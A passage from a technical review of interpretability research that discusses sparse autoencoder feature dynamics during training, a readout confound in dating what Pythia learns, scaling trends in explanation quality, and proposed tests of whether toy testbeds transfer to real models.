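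Another reason for caution is that each SAE trained on at most a few hundred thousand activations, compared with 200 million on SynthSAEBench. Also, about a third of the persistent latents were already weakly active before training began, so some of what the method tracks exists in a random network.

The two studies could both be right, though they seem to disagree about when the important features form. Stecher and colleagues describe 51 of 2,408 active latents, so many other features could have changed later, as Bayazit and colleagues found. Persistence here also refers to when a latent fires, and the directions of the persistent latents kept changing for most of training.

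### A confound in dating what a model learns

Both studies compare internal features with what the model can do, but a model's outputs can be misleading about when it learned something, because it must also learn its readout, the last step, which produces word scores. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps on the words "The keys to the cabinet". With the model's own readout, "is" scored higher than "are". When they applied the finished model's readout to the same activation, "are" scored higher. The activation already contained the information, but the early readout could not yet turn it into the right word scores.

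He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. In the same period, the agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues measured rose from near chance to above 90%, and some of that rise may come from the readout. The relative effects of Bayazit and colleagues' latents also depend on the readout, because they measure changes in the model's output. Stecher and colleagues observe that most persistent latents exist while the model still predicts badly, and an immature readout may partly explain this.

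He and colleagues also trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between activations and outputs sooner, with little effect on final performance. They trained each model only once.

This problem affects any series made from early checkpoints. The logit lens uses the model's readout, so it could fail at an early checkpoint even if the activations contain the answer. Applying the final readout to every checkpoint, alongside a linear probe, would show whether the readout or the activations have changed. Methods for tracking features also need a test where it is known when each feature appears in training. A transformer trained on a dense random grammar is one candidate, because it learns the grammar's levels one after another. An experimenter could use probes to find when each level appears, then check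 whether a crosscoder or a matching procedure gives the same times.

### Evidence from larger models

Comparing models of different sizes is another way to look for a trend. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters. They used five methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influence the model's answer, and measured how well the highlighted areas matched regions marked by people. The largest model scored best in 11 of 90 comparisons between models of the same family. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

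This doesn't show that size makes no difference, because many scores were too low to reveal a trend. One of the two measures selects the most highlighted pixels, as many as the marked region contains, and calculates the fraction that fall inside that region. Random highlighting would score the region's share of the image, which averages 0.30 for pet photographs and 0.014 for X-rays of collapsed lungs. On the pets, three of the five methods scored between 0.32 and 0.37 for every model. On the lungs, all five scored between 0.009 and 0.033.

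The measure also assumes that the classifier uses the marked region. If the classifier relies on something else in the X-ray, an accurate explanation gets a low score. A testbed with a planted cue would remove this ambiguity.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, reports a more encouraging trend in models with built-in interpretability. Before producing word scores, these models express their activations as a sum of labelled concepts from a library of more than 33,000, unlabelled concepts that the model develops itself, and a remainder. The team trained small models over a thousandfold range of computing power, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated them to Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The curve predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale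 would have given about 2.25.

Four interpretability scores also improved with computing power: how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts, how separate these are from the unlabelled ones, how much of the output comes from concepts of either kind, and how well each labelled concept matches the words it promotes. Madsen and colleagues report that results from the small models closely predicted three of these scores at 8 billion parameters.

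Most of this improvement is weak evidence about methods applied after training. Training directly rewards the first two scores and indirectly encourages the third. The third also counts unlabelled concepts, so it could rise even if the output became harder for people to understand. The match between concepts and words is the best evidence, because nothing in training rewards it directly. But the concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models may therefore do badly even on this measure because the library leaves few parameters for anything else, which would exaggerate the improvement.

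Extrapolation is still useful. An experimenter could fit a curve to the share of the gap that an interpretability method closes on small testbeds, then publish a prediction for a much larger testbed before training it. As with Steerling's loss, a curve that can level off is a better choice than a straight line.

### Testing the transfer itself

Toy models have led to practical tools before. Greenspan and colleagues point out that SAEs grew out of a hypothesis about features that researchers first checked in a toy setting and then scaled up. But people can widely adopt a tool even if its results are wrong, so each testbed needs direct tests of whether its results transfer to real models.

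One test is whether methods rank in the same order on the testbed as on real models. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still match exactly, or differ only by a swap of two neighbours, 1 time in 24. Five is therefore close to the minimum for a convincing result, and five variants of one SAE design are not five independent methods. The evidence so far is mixed. TopK's large advantage in the *Sanity Checks* testbed disappeared on real language models, and the improvements Claude found on SynthSAEBench gave inconsistent results on them.

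Ranking interpretability methods on real models requires known correct answers to score them against. Planted rules can supply these, as can simple properties such as a word's first letter. Steerling-8B could also supply them, because each activation after its concept module is a sum that includes thousands of labelled directions, which the model uses to choose its words. An experimenter could train an SAE on these activations, using real text and a large model, and still compare its latents with the labelled directions.

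SynthSAEBench reproduces several SAE problems that researchers had already seen in real models, including absorption. This is useful but fairly weak evidence that its results hold for real models, because its builders knew about those problems when they designed it. Reproducing a failure that nobody had in mind would be stronger evidence.

Stecher and colleagues found a suitable case in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active SAE latents fell from 612 to 39. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. With ten times as much training, the SAE had 38 active latents instead of 37. The model's loss kept improving throughout, so its behaviour did not reveal the problem.

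From the start of that period to the end of training, the layer's effective rank fell from 84 to 13. Stecher and colleagues suggest that an SAE with 32 active latents can't usefully divide about 13 dimensions of similar importance. But low rank can't be the whole explanation, because one layer of Pythia-410M had an effective rank of 6 and its SAE worked. In the failing layer, a few extremely large activations also disappeared, and the remaining variation shifted towards the directions the readout uses. An experimenter could generate artificial activations with each of these changes, first separately and then together. If one combination caused the same collapse, the experiment would reproduce a real failure in the testbed and provide evidence of its likely cause.

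The hardest test is to predict a failure before anyone has seen it, which Michaud and colleagues attempted. If SAEs divide up common manifolds, many latents should point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, they found at most about 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the 262,000-latent SAE they examined most closely, the neighbour in each of these pairs did not fire once in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing anything up. For the image classifier InceptionV1, a substantial share of latents did have very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

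The prediction therefore failed on the language model and remains undecided on the image model. The negative result also applies only to manifolds with few dimensions. If 10,000 latents were spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions, the cosine between neighbours would be only around 0.9, and the search would have missed them. A better test would generate activations containing manifolds with different numbers of dimensions, measure how close the latents come to each other in each case, and use those results to set the cutoff before examining the real SAE.
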